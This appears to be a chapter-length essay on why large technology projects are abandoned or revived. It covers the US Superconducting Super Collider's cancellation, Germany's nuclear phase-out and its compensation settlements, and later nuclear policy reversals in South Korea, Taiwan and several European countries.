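On October 19 a supporter of the collider tried to block a direct vote on it and lost, 264 to 159. The House then voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to end the project. "The House was wrong, but they have a right to be wrong," Johnston said afterwards, according to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993). The Senate accepted the result on October 27 by passing the whole bill, 89 to 11.

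The House margin against the collider had grown from 51 votes in 1992 to 139. The Senate had overcome the 1992 vote, but the collider needed new money from both chambers every year, so the House could stop it alone if it held firm. The stopgap law that kept DOE running was also about to expire, which put pressure on the Senate to settle.

The 1992 elections contributed less to this result than their timing suggests, because the previous House had already voted to kill the project. Many new members had promised to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider in what AIP called the key House vote. If that was the October vote, returning members also opposed it, 201 to 111.

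### What Congress paid to stop

Congress left the $640 million in the bill but changed its purpose from building the collider to closing it, so cancellation saved nothing in the first year. With $95 million left over from 1993, DOE had $735 million for the shutdown.

DOE's estimate of the termination cost fell from $1.1 billion in October 1993 to $695 million in February 1994 and $568 million in March. The last two figures excluded any settlement with Texas. The March estimate included $173 million to close subcontracts and $78 million for severance. Laid-off employees received 60 days' pay and $15,000 each. The estimate for restoring the site fell from $110 million to $25 million after consultants advised DOE to let the tunnel fill with water instead of refilling it with earth.

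DOE also applied the continuation rule to individual contracts. It ended all but two of 1,278 subcontracts. One of the two, worth $3.1 million, needed another $544,000 of work, while a settlement would have cost about $632,000, so the contractor finished the components for the cancelled collider.

Texas asked for a refund of $539 million. DOE agreed that the state had invested about $500 million but was still negotiating how much it owed the state, according to GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994). The facilities proved hard to reuse. A businessman bought the site in 2006 to build a data storage center but died before building it. A chemical manufacturer took over the site in 2012.

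### Cost, management or a weak coalition

Rising cost is the most common explanation for the cancellation, and it fits the early votes. Support in the House fell from 78 to 60 percent between 1989 and 1991, while the official estimate rose from $5.9 billion to $8.25 billion. The comparison between the two votes is rough because the 1989 amendment would only have reduced the project's funding. Support fell another 16 points by June 1992, although the official estimate had not changed since January 1991. The balanced-budget debate explains this second drop better.

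Thomas Kirk, who helped to close down the laboratory, argued that other physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still received the money to finish. He said of the collider's estimate, "This number, in my judgment, was not what killed the SSC." His comparison shows that a doubled cost is not enough to end a project, but the increase may still have hurt this one. Clinton's request for 1994 was about 0.2 percent of a $300 billion deficit, so ending the collider could not balance the budget. But members of Congress could vote against a large, familiar number, and the laboratory's own spokesman conceded that the project had become "a symbol for cutting the budget deficit".

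The project was mismanaged, but much of the evidence came too late to explain the House's first vote to stop it. GAO published its report on the overruns in February 1993, eight months after that vote. Representative John Dingell held an eight-hour hearing on contract management six days after the second vote, and it produced no proof of outright fraud, according to AIP's *SSC Contract Management is the Focus of Dingell Hearing* (1993). Riordan thinks the project was under better control by then because its new manager, the physicist John Rees, had finally got the cost system running.

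Distrust of DOE predated these reports. In May 1991 Boehlert had accused the department of "clever evasions, wishful thinking, erroneous arithmetic, broken promises and outright lies", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Poor management probably hurt the project most by making every new estimate hard to believe. A member of Congress willing to pay $11 billion could not be sure that the next estimate would stay below $13 billion.

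The overruns and the deficit do not explain why so few members of Congress resisted cancellation. By 1993 the collider had strong defenders in Texas and among high-energy physicists, but few elsewhere. A project with broader support might have survived both problems, and Congress tested this almost immediately.

### The space station's one-vote escape

On June 23, 1993, the House rejected by a single vote an amendment to end NASA's space station, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The next day it voted to end the collider, which only 150 members supported, so dozens must have voted to keep the station and stop the collider. The House had also favored the station over the collider the year before, when it voted 237 to 181 to keep the station and 232 to 181 against the collider.

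The collider and the space station faced the same House and the same deficit, and AIP noted that the station had many of the collider's problems. The main difference, according to AIP, was that the station supported far more jobs, spread over more of the country. A collider spokesman said the project was large enough to attract attention but, unlike the station, too small for its jobs to outweigh the case for stopping it.

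This is good evidence that a broad coalition matters, although jobs were not the only difference. The station had foreign partners and was easier to explain to the public, and NASA had just redesigned it. The June vote was also on a bill to authorize the station, not the one to fund it. Members who wanted to cut something could give up the collider and keep the station, so the station's survival may even have made the collider easier to cancel. A one-vote margin also does not suggest that jobs made the station safe. If one supporter had changed sides, the House would have rejected both programs in the same week, though the Senate might still have saved the station, which it had supported by 63 to 34 in 1992.

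### Why CERN finished its collider

CERN approved the LHC in 1996 at an estimated cost of 2.8 billion Swiss francs. By 2009 the cost had risen about 54 percent, to more than 4.3 billion. A magnet failure in 2008 caused a long delay, but CERN completed the machine, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The total, including labor and equipment from participating countries, approached $10 billion. That is close to what the SSC would have cost, although the prices are from different years.

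Part of the explanation is technical. CERN put the LHC in an existing 27-kilometer tunnel and relied on a team that had worked on accelerators for decades. DOE had to set up a new laboratory in Texas, where physicists often clashed with engineers from the defense industry. Riordan and two co-authors estimate that building the collider in Texas instead of beside an existing laboratory near Chicago added about $2 billion to its cost.

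CERN also did things in a different order. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb point out that it had commitments from more than 20 countries before it gave the LHC final approval. Its governing council, which represents the science ministries of its member states, had already considered the interests of other sciences and adjusted the project to them. The council, which usually decides by consensus, also dealt with a large cost overrun that appeared in 2001. No single parliament could end the project through an annual vote. The treaty between Britain and France gave Concorde similar protection.

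Riordan concludes that the SSC was too large for one country and that a smaller collider at an existing laboratory would probably have survived. The second claim is doubtful. DOE had been building a smaller collider, Isabelle, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, but abandoned it in the early 1980s after its magnets had failed and CERN had found the particles it was meant to discover. Physicists supported that decision because they wanted the money for the SSC. A smaller project would have been easier to afford, but a European rival could still have made its intended discoveries first.

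In January 1993 the outgoing energy secretary, James Watkins, recommended that Congress provide all the remaining federal money for the SSC, which he put at $5.5 billion, in a single year. That would have removed the need for annual votes and given the SSC some of the LHC's protection. Clinton instead requested $640 million for one year.

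## Germany's exit from nuclear power, 1998–2023

In 2000 Germany had 19 working reactors, which supplied about 30 percent of its electricity. By April 2023 it had closed them all. These reactors should have been very hard to close by the usual reasoning about entrenchment, because they had customers, permanent staff, owners who earned money from them and licences with no expiry date. Few people depended on Zwentendorf, Shoreham or the Super Collider, because they had produced nothing useful when governments gave them up.

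### Kalkar, Wackersdorf and the rise of the Greens

Germany had abandoned several nuclear projects before the phase-out began. One was a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder turns uranium that ordinary reactors can't use into plutonium fuel, and German planners wanted one because the country had little uranium of its own. A German, Belgian and Dutch company began building it in 1973. According to Kirchhof, the cost rose from an expected 500 million marks to 7 billion.

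The builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985 and filled its cooling circuits with liquid sodium, leaving only the nuclear fuel to be loaded. That required a licence from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, because Germany divides nuclear licensing between the federal government and the states. The state's Social Democratic minister, Friedhelm Farthmann, refused, arguing that nobody could calculate the risks. The federal government, led by the Christian Democrats, could have forced the state to issue the licence. But after Chernobyl, with a federal election due in January 1987, its ministers did not want sole responsibility for the reactor.

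Keeping the Kalkar plant ready cost 105 million marks a year. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast, and the power companies lost interest. International partners had helped to protect Concorde, but Kalkar's partners could not supply the licence it lacked. In March 1991 the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, ended the project, partly because starting the reactor would contaminate it, which would be expensive and rule out any other use of the buildings. LILCO had faced the same drawback at Shoreham and run its reactor anyway. In 1995 a Dutch entrepreneur bought the Kalkar site for about €2.5 million and turned it into an amusement park.

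Another abandoned project was a plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Accounts disagree about why it ended. Kirchhof's book treats its end as a victory for protesters, who had occupied the site and fought the police there. *The Back-End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle in Germany After the Agreement* (Spann 2001), a paper from the electricity company E.ON, says the plant proved much more expensive than expected while French and British reprocessing plants had spare capacity. The two explanations are compatible, because protest delays a project and raises its cost, and a cheap substitute lets the owner abandon it.

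The protests had begun in the 1970s at Wyhl, in the southwest, where wine growers feared the effects of a planned reactor's cooling towers. Protesters occupied the site, and the reactor was never built. In 1980 the movement helped found the Greens, a party that entered the federal parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats had promoted nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, but after Chernobyl they resolved to end it within ten years. The last new German reactor started in 1989. By the mid-1990s the government, the power companies and the unions had agreed that nobody would build another without a general consensus, and two attempts to reach that consensus had failed.

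### The agreement of 2000

In September 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens won a majority together, although the Greens had only 6.7 percent of the vote. Their coalition program called for an irreversible phase-out by law. The new environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, a Green, first tried to ban the reprocessing of spent fuel starting in 1999. The French and British governments objected because German companies had binding contracts with reprocessing plants in France and Britain, and Trittin had to give way.

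In the negotiations that followed, each side could seriously harm the other. The power companies' unlimited licences had strong legal guarantees, so a forced closure might have cost the state a great deal in compensation. The Greens threatened to restrict the licences without compensation anyway, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. The government also had an informal veto over the reactors, much like Suffolk County's over Shoreham, because operators had to ship spent fuel out of their storage pools to make room for more, and these shipments needed official approval. The authorities had halted shipments to France and Britain in 1998, after inspectors found radioactive contamination on some of them, and Spann expected several plants to run out of storage space in early 2001.

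Chancellor Gerhard Schröder and the companies reached an agreement on June 14, 2000. They limited each reactor's output instead of setting a closing date. Nuclear Engineering International reported that all the reactors together could produce another 2,630 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 15 years of output at the rate of 2001, the industry's record year. The general formula for a single reactor was

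E = 1.055 × R × (32 − a)

where E is the electricity it could still produce, R is its average annual output in its five best years between 1990 and 1999, and a is its age in years at the start of 2000. The factor 1.055 allowed for future improvements in performance. A 12-year-old reactor that had averaged 10 TWh in its best years could therefore produce another 211 TWh.

Under the formula, if protests, repairs or a dispute over spent fuel stopped a reactor for a year, the owner kept the unused allowance and could use it later. Owners could also transfer allowances between reactors. E.ON decided to close its old plant at Stade in 2003, a year early, and use the rest of its allowance elsewhere. RWE, another large power company, gave up on restarting a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich that a court had shut in 1988, and received an allowance of 107 TWh to use at its other plants.

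Transfers from new reactors to old ones were more controversial because they kept the oldest plants open. The 357-megawatt reactor at Obrigheim had an allowance of 8.7 TWh, less than three years of output at full power. Its owner, EnBW, wanted to run it for five more years using allowance transferred from a newer reactor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that EnBW's chief executive said Schröder had informally approved this, and that the Greens promised to resist it. The plant received a smaller transfer and closed in 2005.

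Four companies signed the agreement in June 2001, according to edie's *Germany pulls the plug on nuclear power*, and parliament turned its main points into law in April 2002. Germany had just opened its electricity market to competition, and Spann's account suggests the companies accepted the agreement because they wanted predictable conditions for the capital they had already invested. The government promised to let fuel shipments resume and not to obstruct the reactors for political reasons. RWE's chief executive, Dietmar Kuhnt, said the industry intended "to use nuclear energy for as long as possible without any political interference", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

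The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, considers the agreement a compromise that saved face for the government and secured uninterrupted operation. That understates what the owners gave up, since a reactor closed after about 32 years may still have decades of use left, and regulators in Japan have since approved some for 60. But 32 years gave the owners time to recover most of their investment, so the state in effect compensated them with operating time instead of public money. Sweden's 2010 deadline had followed similar logic, but German law specified how much electricity each reactor could still produce. *Closure of Nuclear Power Plants in Germany, Sweden and France* attributes Germany's greater progress to a legal framework that needed no further political action once it had started.

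### Extension, Fukushima and reversal

The agreement also gave the companies time to wait for a friendlier government. The Christian Democrats had promised to reverse it, and an owner could postpone a reactor's closure by generating less electricity with it. By September 2009, when Chancellor Angela Merkel won a majority with the pro-nuclear Free Democrats, only two reactors, Stade and Obrigheim, had closed. In October 2010 parliament extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by fourteen. It needed only a simple majority to undo the phase-out, which would not have been enough to undo Austria's ban.

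The extension lasted less than five months. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. On March 27 the Christian Democrats lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state they had governed for almost 58 years, and a Green politician became its premier. At the end of June parliament voted 513 to 79 to permanently close those seven reactors and an eighth that was already idle, and to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

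Merkel did not need a new plan to close the reactors. The closing dates roughly matched the 2002 timetable, and all the reactors would be about 31 to 36 years old when they closed. The companies had already agreed once to operate within such limits. Public attention to an accident tends to fade before opponents of a technology can develop a plan, but Germany's opponents of nuclear power had developed theirs a decade earlier. The approaching state election gave Merkel a reason to act quickly. The Fukushima accident alone cannot explain the German decision, because in 2011 Switzerland also decided not to replace its reactors, while Britain confirmed its plans to build new ones.

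### What the reversal cost the state

The 2011 law kept the output limit but added a final shutdown date for each reactor, which the companies had not accepted in 2000. An owner could reach that date before using its full output allowance. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out. It ruled that parliament could withdraw, without compensation, the extra operating years it had granted in 2010. But the state owed RWE and Vattenfall some compensation for output from the 2002 allowances that they could no longer use in their own reactors. It also had to compensate reactor owners for investments made in the few months when they could rely on the extension. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but in 2020 the court found that the law was inadequate and had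 never taken effect. In March 2021 the government settled with the companies for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The companies dropped their remaining claims, including an international arbitration case in which Vattenfall had sought more than €4 billion.

The state paid little compared with what the owners lost. The reactors produced 141 TWh in 2010, and the extension would have let them run for an average of about 11.5 more years, enough to produce roughly 1,600 TWh more. At a profit of only €10 per megawatt-hour, that would have been worth about €16 billion before discounting. Italy's compensation was more than twice Germany's, for a much smaller program, partly because Italy stopped a large plant during construction, while most German owners had already earned back their investment. The German state also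 benefited from the earlier agreement, because the court used the 2002 allowances to decide what the companies could reasonably expect.

### The last three reactors

Three reactors were still running in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and then cut its gas deliveries to Germany. The cuts strengthened the case for keeping the reactors open. The Free Democrats, who were governing with the Social Democrats and the Greens, wanted to run them until 2024. The Greens wanted to close one on time and keep the other two in reserve. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the dispute by ordering that all three be allowed to run until April 15, 2023. They closed on that date, although polls by then showed that most Germans opposed the closure.

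By this point the phase-out had become hard to reverse. The three remaining reactors supplied only about 6 percent of Germany's electricity, so closing them was a much smaller step than closing all 19 would have been in 2000. Their owners had planned for closure and had not ordered fuel for later years, and new fuel would have taken more than a year to arrive. Each earlier closure had reduced the country's dependence on nuclear power and the number of people with a reason to defend it.

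### Why Germany and not Britain

In *Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany And the UK* (2015), Johnstone and Stirling asked why Germany gave up nuclear power while Britain, whose nuclear industry was weaker, planned to build more. They compared the two countries on nine criteria from earlier research on technological change and nuclear policy. For each criterion, they asked which country would be more likely to abandon nuclear power, all else being equal.

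| Criterion | Germany | Britain | Likelier to phase out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market conditions | More state coordination and public spending | More liberal market | Britain |
| Dependence on nuclear power, 2010 | 22% of electricity | 16% of electricity | Britain |
| Nuclear industry | Some of the world's best-performing reactors | Poor results on most measures | Britain |
| Renewable resources | Smaller and more expensive | 40% of Europe's wind potential | Britain |
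| Renewables industry | 371,000 jobs | 103,000 jobs | Germany, slightly |
| Military nuclear activity | None | About 225 warheads, nuclear submarines | Germany, slightly |
| Political institutions | Federal, proportional voting, strong Greens | Centralized, two main parties | Germany |
| Protest and public opinion | Large, sustained protests | Smaller protests | Germany |
| Rank for democratic quality among 30 democracies | 11th | 26th | Germany |

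The first four criteria concern the nuclear industry and its competitors, and all four wrongly predict that Britain, rather than Germany, would abandon nuclear power. Market conditions, for example, favored nuclear power in Germany because reactors have usually needed strong state support. Another criterion, the renewables industry, gave a mixed result, since Germany's was larger by 2015 but Britain had devoted more of its renewables research budget to wind power in the 1980s. The remaining criteria, which concern politics more broadly, correctly point to Germany. Johnstone and Stirling again concluded that only these broader factors clearly predicted what happened in the revised version of their study, *Comparing nuclear trajectories in Germany and the United Kingdom* (2019). They attribute the difference mainly to the "qualities of democracy", meaning how far a country's institutions let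 people challenge established interests.

The rankings are weak evidence for this. The gap of 15 places in the table shrinks to five in two other rankings that Johnstone and Stirling cite, and a rank doesn't show how greater democracy would lead a country to close a reactor. German history provides better evidence. Proportional voting gave a party with less than 7 percent of the vote a place in government, where it could demand a phase-out. In Britain, where the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat, the Greens did not elect a member of parliament until 2010. Germany's federal system let North Rhine-Westphalia refuse Kalkar its licence and made an election in Baden-Württemberg a test of Merkel's nuclear policy. Opponents in Britain had fewer ways to block nuclear power, except in Scotland, whose government opposes new reactors and can refuse them planning consent.

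Public opinion explains less of Germany's exit than it seems to. In 1982, 52 percent of Germans favored new nuclear power, compared with 34 percent of Britons. A few months after Chernobyl, 70 percent of Germans and 75 percent of Britons opposed it. Germany's anti-nuclear movement was larger and more persistent, but Johnstone and Stirling point out that large movements elsewhere did not have the same effect. A 1977 protest in Spain drew more than 200,000 people but led to no comparable change of policy. France also had very large protests, yet it became the country most dependent on nuclear electricity.

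The military explanation is that a country with nuclear submarines needs reactor engineers and suppliers, and a civil program helps to maintain them. In Britain, Rolls-Royce builds the reactors for the navy's submarines. In 2015 Johnstone and Stirling left open whether this explained British policy, because Britain formally separates its civil and military programs and its policy documents hardly mention a connection. In *Hidden military implications of ‘building back’ with new nuclear in the UK* (2021), they asked whether Britain would be building nuclear power stations without pressure from the military lobby. The idea could explain why British governments kept supporting an industry with a poor commercial record. It cannot explain why Sweden and Finland kept nuclear power, since neither has nuclear weapons or nuclear-powered submarines.

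### Objections to the democratic explanation

Comparing two countries cannot separate the effects of nine criteria, and Johnstone and Stirling acknowledge that they found a correlation, not a cause. Finland fits their argument least well. It placed second of 30 in the table's democracy ranking, and its Greens joined a national government in 1995, three years before Germany's, but it continued to build reactors.

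The comparison also sets Germany's closures against Britain's plans. The British government planned about 16 gigawatts of new reactors by 2030, but companies have started construction at only two sites, Hinkley Point and Sizewell. Most of Britain's older reactors have closed because of their age, so the two countries' actions differed less than their announced policies. British politicians could support nuclear power for years without paying for much of it, whereas German politicians had to take working plants away from their owners.

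Johnstone and Stirling's measure of the German industry's strength is also a problem. Germany's reactors ran very well, but good performance does not create the same political support as new construction. The companies that had built the reactors had no orders at home after the 1980s and looked for other work, some of it in wind power. Siemens, which had helped build all the reactors, merged its reactor business into a French-led company in 2001. That left the power companies to defend the existing plants with little help from manufacturers or construction workers. Johnstone and Stirling expected a strong industry to resist closure, but the German industry may already have been politically weak by 2000.

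Their nine criteria also leave out coal, which supplied 54 percent of Germany's electricity in 2001. Jewell (2017) argues that an alliance with the coal lobby led to both the rapid growth of renewables and the end of nuclear power in Germany. The Social Democrats had long represented miners and coal regions. Electricity demand was stagnating around 2000, so coal, nuclear power and wind could not all expand, and closing reactors left more of the market to coal. The coalition that agreed to the phase-out also exempted coal from a new energy tax and continued to subsidize mining. Even Kalkar fits this account, since it was in North Rhine-Westphalia, the country's main coal-mining state.

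Coal explains how the Social Democrats could agree with the Greens, but not why they changed their position in 1986, just after Chernobyl. Nor does it explain Merkel's reversal in 2011, since the Christian Democrats had voted only months earlier for a plan that would have sharply reduced coal use. Her reversal owed more to the Fukushima accident and the state election. Germany's location may also have helped. Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the comparison with Britain notes that Germany lies at the center of the European grid and can trade electricity with many neighbors, while Britain worried more about shortages.

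### The case that the exit was a mistake

The main criticism of the phase-out is that Germany closed the wrong plants. *A Tale of Two Decarbonizations*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that advocates nuclear power, compares Germany with Britain on this point. Both countries got about 35 percent of their electricity from renewables, but Britain used the opportunity to phase out coal, while Germany was phasing out nuclear power, its largest source of clean energy. According to the institute, each government chose the energy source that was politically easiest to attack.

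Isar 2, one of the last three German reactors to close, generated 12.3 TWh in 1999, more than any other reactor in the world that year. Coal plants emitting 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would have released about 11 million tonnes to produce the same electricity. Under the continuation rule, closing such a productive plant is hard to justify unless the risk of an accident counts heavily.

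Supporters of the exit give that risk great weight, and they add that Germany still has no permanent site for its most dangerous nuclear waste. Wind and solar output grew by more than nuclear output fell, and coal-fired generation dropped by about half between 2010 and 2023. Critics reply that the same turbines and panels could have replaced even more coal if the reactors had stayed open.

This reply assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. The same coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed the renewable energy law of 2000, which guaranteed producers a fixed price for 20 years and led to rapid growth in both. If Jewell is right about the alliance behind these policies, Germany might have built fewer wind turbines had it kept its reactors. The exit would then have done less harm to the climate than a comparison of one reactor with one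 coal plant suggests. This defense is much weaker for the 2022 decision, because the renewables industry was well established by then and no longer depended on closing the last three reactors.

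## Nuclear phase-outs completed, stopped and undone, 2011–2026

Germany completed its phase-out, but others have been less durable. South Korea resumed work on two reactors that its president had promised to cancel. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and 18 months later its voters rejected the policy behind the closure. Belgium, Switzerland, Sweden and Italy have repealed or weakened their phase-outs, or have begun to. Few of these reversals have put a reactor back into service, because reopening or replacing a plant takes years.

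### South Korea's citizens' panel

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power, which supplied about a third of the country's electricity. Five reactors were under construction, three of them nearly complete. The other two, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were 28.8 percent complete, or 10.4 percent counting only physical construction, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The state-run operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, had spent about $1.4 billion on the pair. Carnegie estimated that cancelling them would bring the total loss to $2.3 billion, which implies a termination cost of about $900 million.

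During the campaign Moon had also proposed reconsidering Shin-Kori 3 and 4. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, report that the government dropped this idea because work on them was more than 90 percent complete. Dropping it was sensible under the continuation rule, since finishing the reactors would cost little. The economic argument for finishing Shin-Kori 5 and 6 was much weaker because nine tenths of the physical work remained.

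Moon left the decision to a panel of citizens and promised to accept the result. Work stopped in July for three months, which cost the operator about 100 billion won ($88 million). A committee of nine people with no declared position on nuclear power ran the process, and both sides could reject candidates for the committee. It surveyed 20,006 people by telephone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. The randomly selected panel then studied the arguments for about a month and met for three days of debate.

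Of the 471 panelists, 59.5 percent voted to resume construction and 40.5 percent to stop it for good. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that the number of undecided panelists fell from about 130 to about 13 over the final three days, and that the undecided had moved toward resuming construction. Support for the reactors rose in every age group, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. Panelists who gave more weight to a stable electricity supply and the cost of generating power tended to favor finishing the reactors, while those who cared more about safety and the environment tended to favor stopping.

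Supporters of the reactors often cited the money already spent. Participedia, an online database of public participation, describes sunk costs as the critics' main objection to halting the work. In the Dissolve essay *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a journalist who supported the phase-out complains that industry officials kept repeating the argument and that most of the media spread it instead of correcting it. The journalist believes it influenced most of the panel. The surveys can't confirm this, because past spending was not among the six considerations that Kim and colleagues analyzed.

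The same essay gives more weight to the plight of people whose livelihoods depended on the reactors. It argues that this did most to win over the majority, while opponents offered only an abstract picture of the future. The survey results are compatible with this. The effect on regional and national industry was the only consideration whose importance to the panelists changed significantly between the last two surveys. As with the American space station, the threat to jobs may have protected the project more than the sunk cost did.

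Huang and colleagues doubt that the process was fair to the reactors' opponents. The government restricted the main question to two reactors and refused to give extra places to young people and residents near nuclear plants. It chose a three-month process partly to fit the timetable of its next electricity plan. The industry also had more money, more experts and friendlier media. Yet the president who set up the panel wanted to stop the reactors, and one environmental activist had assumed that the panel was meant to justify this, but the panel did not support stopping them.

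The panel also voted on the country's general nuclear policy. Of its members, 53.2 percent wanted to reduce dependence on nuclear power, 35.5 percent wanted to keep it the same and 9.7 percent wanted to expand it. Moon accepted both results, so he let construction resume and continued the phase-out. But *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) noted that the new reactors were expected to run until 2082, long after Moon's promised deadline for ending nuclear power. As in Sweden, a distant deadline left most of the work to later governments.

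Moon's conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, abandoned the policy after taking office in 2022. The next president, Lee Jae-myung, belongs to Moon's party but did not revive the policy. In January 2026 Lee's government decided to go ahead with two more large reactors. *Two New Nuclear Reactors to Proceed as Planned* (The Financial News, 2026) called this the official end of the phase-out. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government had again consulted opinion surveys before deciding.

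### How Taiwan closed its reactors

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986. Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) explains that this was at first also a way to challenge the authoritarian Kuomintang (KMT) government, which had built the island's three nuclear plants. After winning the presidency in 2000, the DPP cancelled a fourth plant, Lungmen, when its two reactors were about a third complete. Work resumed the following year after a legal appeal.

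In April 2014, with the first Lungmen reactor almost finished, Taiwan's KMT government mothballed it and halted work on the second in response to political discord. By then Taiwan had spent almost NT$300 billion ($9.9 billion) on the plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Taiwan*. The Taipei Times (2019) reported two estimates for finishing the plant, which differed much more on time than on cost. One was NT$50 billion and two or three years, assuming no political interference. The other, an official estimate, was NT$60 billion to NT$70 billion and at least ten years.

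Even the highest of these figures is only about $850 per kilowatt of capacity, an eighth of what Shoreham had cost. If the plant was safe, finishing it was probably the right choice under the continuation rule. But in 2013 geologists had found several faults under the site, including one directly beneath the plant, and in December 2021 a majority of voters rejected a restart.

The six working reactors took longer to close. The DPP returned to power in 2016 and passed a law requiring all of them to stop by 2025. Supporters of nuclear power then petitioned for a referendum to repeal the deadline. The election commission refused 24,000 late signatures and found the petition 2,326 short, but a court ordered it to count the late signatures. In November 2018, 59 percent of voters chose repeal.

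The deadline disappeared from Taiwan's law, but the government continued the phase-out. An official argued that voters had abolished only the timetable. The reactors had 40-year licenses, so the government could close each one by declining to extend its license. This made the phase-out easier to carry out than in Sweden, where every closure had required a new decision.

The DPP also changed the referendum law in 2019 so that referendums no longer took place on the same day as general elections. This made it harder to reach the required number of yes votes, a quarter of the electorate. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant in the south, closed on May 17, 2025. Three days later the opposition-controlled legislature called a referendum on restarting the plant, according to Reccessary's *Debating Maanshan nuclear plant restart*. Most of those who voted that August said yes, but turnout was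 only 29.5 percent, so about 85 percent of them would have had to agree for the referendum to pass.

Another change to the law in 2025 let referendums be held alongside elections again, as Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reported. On November 28, 2026, the day of local elections, voters considered a broader KMT proposal to abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. The party argued that Taiwan's semiconductor and AI industries needed the electricity. Turnout more than doubled to 62.8 percent, and the proposal passed by 7.43 million votes to 4.56 million, according to the preliminary count in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).

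The result may be weaker evidence of voters' views on nuclear power than the margin suggests. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist, told the Associated Press that the subject hardly came up in the campaign and that the KMT wanted it on the ballot to bring out its own voters (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

The referendum gives the government a mandate to change its policy, but it does not require any plant to restart or automatically repeal the phase-out goal that the DPP wrote into an environmental law in 2002. The cabinet said it would respect the result but allow a restart only if the plant was safe, a solution for its waste was in place and there was social consensus.

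These conditions make it easy for a reluctant government to delay. In April 2026 the anti-nuclear group WISE International (2026) reported disagreement over whether temporary storage would count as a solution for the waste and what would show a consensus. But the DPP has become less hostile to nuclear power. President Lai Ching-te has not ruled it out, and the state utility, Taipower, applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan. The regulator finished reviewing the plan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026), but Taipower must still carry out safety inspections and submit another report. The economics minister has given 2028 as the earliest restart date.

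### Four reversals in Europe

Belgium's 2003 phase-out law limited reactors to 40 years of operation and banned new ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government agreed with the plants' owner, Engie, to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025, making new reactors legal again. Two older reactors, Tihange 1 and Doel 2, still closed that autumn.

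Switzerland adopted a milder policy. In 2017, 58 percent of voters approved a law that banned licenses for new plants but let existing ones run as long as they were safe. The owner of one reactor, Mühleberg, chose to close it in 2019, leaving four. In August 2025 the government sent parliament a bill to lift the ban. Opponents of any such law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Eder and Stadelmann-Steffen (2023) argue in *Bringing the political system (back) into social tipping relevant to sustainability* that this kind of direct democracy makes political decisions reversible in principle, though a country may not return to exactly where it was.

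Sweden, whose voters had endorsed a phase-out in 1980, changed its law in 2010 to let owners replace old reactors. No owner did, and by the end of 2020 they had closed four of the ten reactors operating in 2010, mainly because they were losing money. In 2023 the government set a target of at least 2,500 megawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2035. To attract investors, it offered state loans for up to 75 percent of construction costs and contracts guaranteeing a stable price for 40 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In late 2025 the state-owned utility Vattenfall was still negotiating the terms on which it might build a reactor. Everyone the magazine consulted considered politics the main risk, especially a change of government.

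Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and has none to restart. A government plan to build new plants ended in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, when about 94 percent of voters rejected it in a referendum. In September 2026 the Senate approved a return to nuclear power, World Nuclear News reported. The bill authorizes the government to write rules for new plants but does not order any to be built.

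Of these four countries, only Belgium changed its policy in time to keep reactors that would otherwise have closed. The others must persuade a company to build new ones, and a company considering a plant that may run for 60 years has to allow for the policy changing again.

### Why a closed plant is hard to reopen

Taiwan's four nuclear plants are at different stages between working and abandoned. World Nuclear News' *Restart of two Taiwanese plants feasible, ministry says* gives the assessments of the first three.

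| Plant | Reactors | Last in use | Condition | Prospect of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maanshan | 2 × 936 MW | 2024 and 2025 | Equipment intact, fuel removed from the reactors | 2028 at the earliest |
| Kuosheng | 2 × 985 MW | 2021 and 2023 | Equipment intact, used fuel still in the reactors | Feasible, but later than Maanshan |
| Chinshan | 2 × 604 MW | Formally closed 2018 and 2019 | Most of the important generating equipment dismantled | Ruled out |
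| Lungmen | 2 × 1,350 MW | Never | Sealed, construction license expired | Rejected by voters in 2021 |

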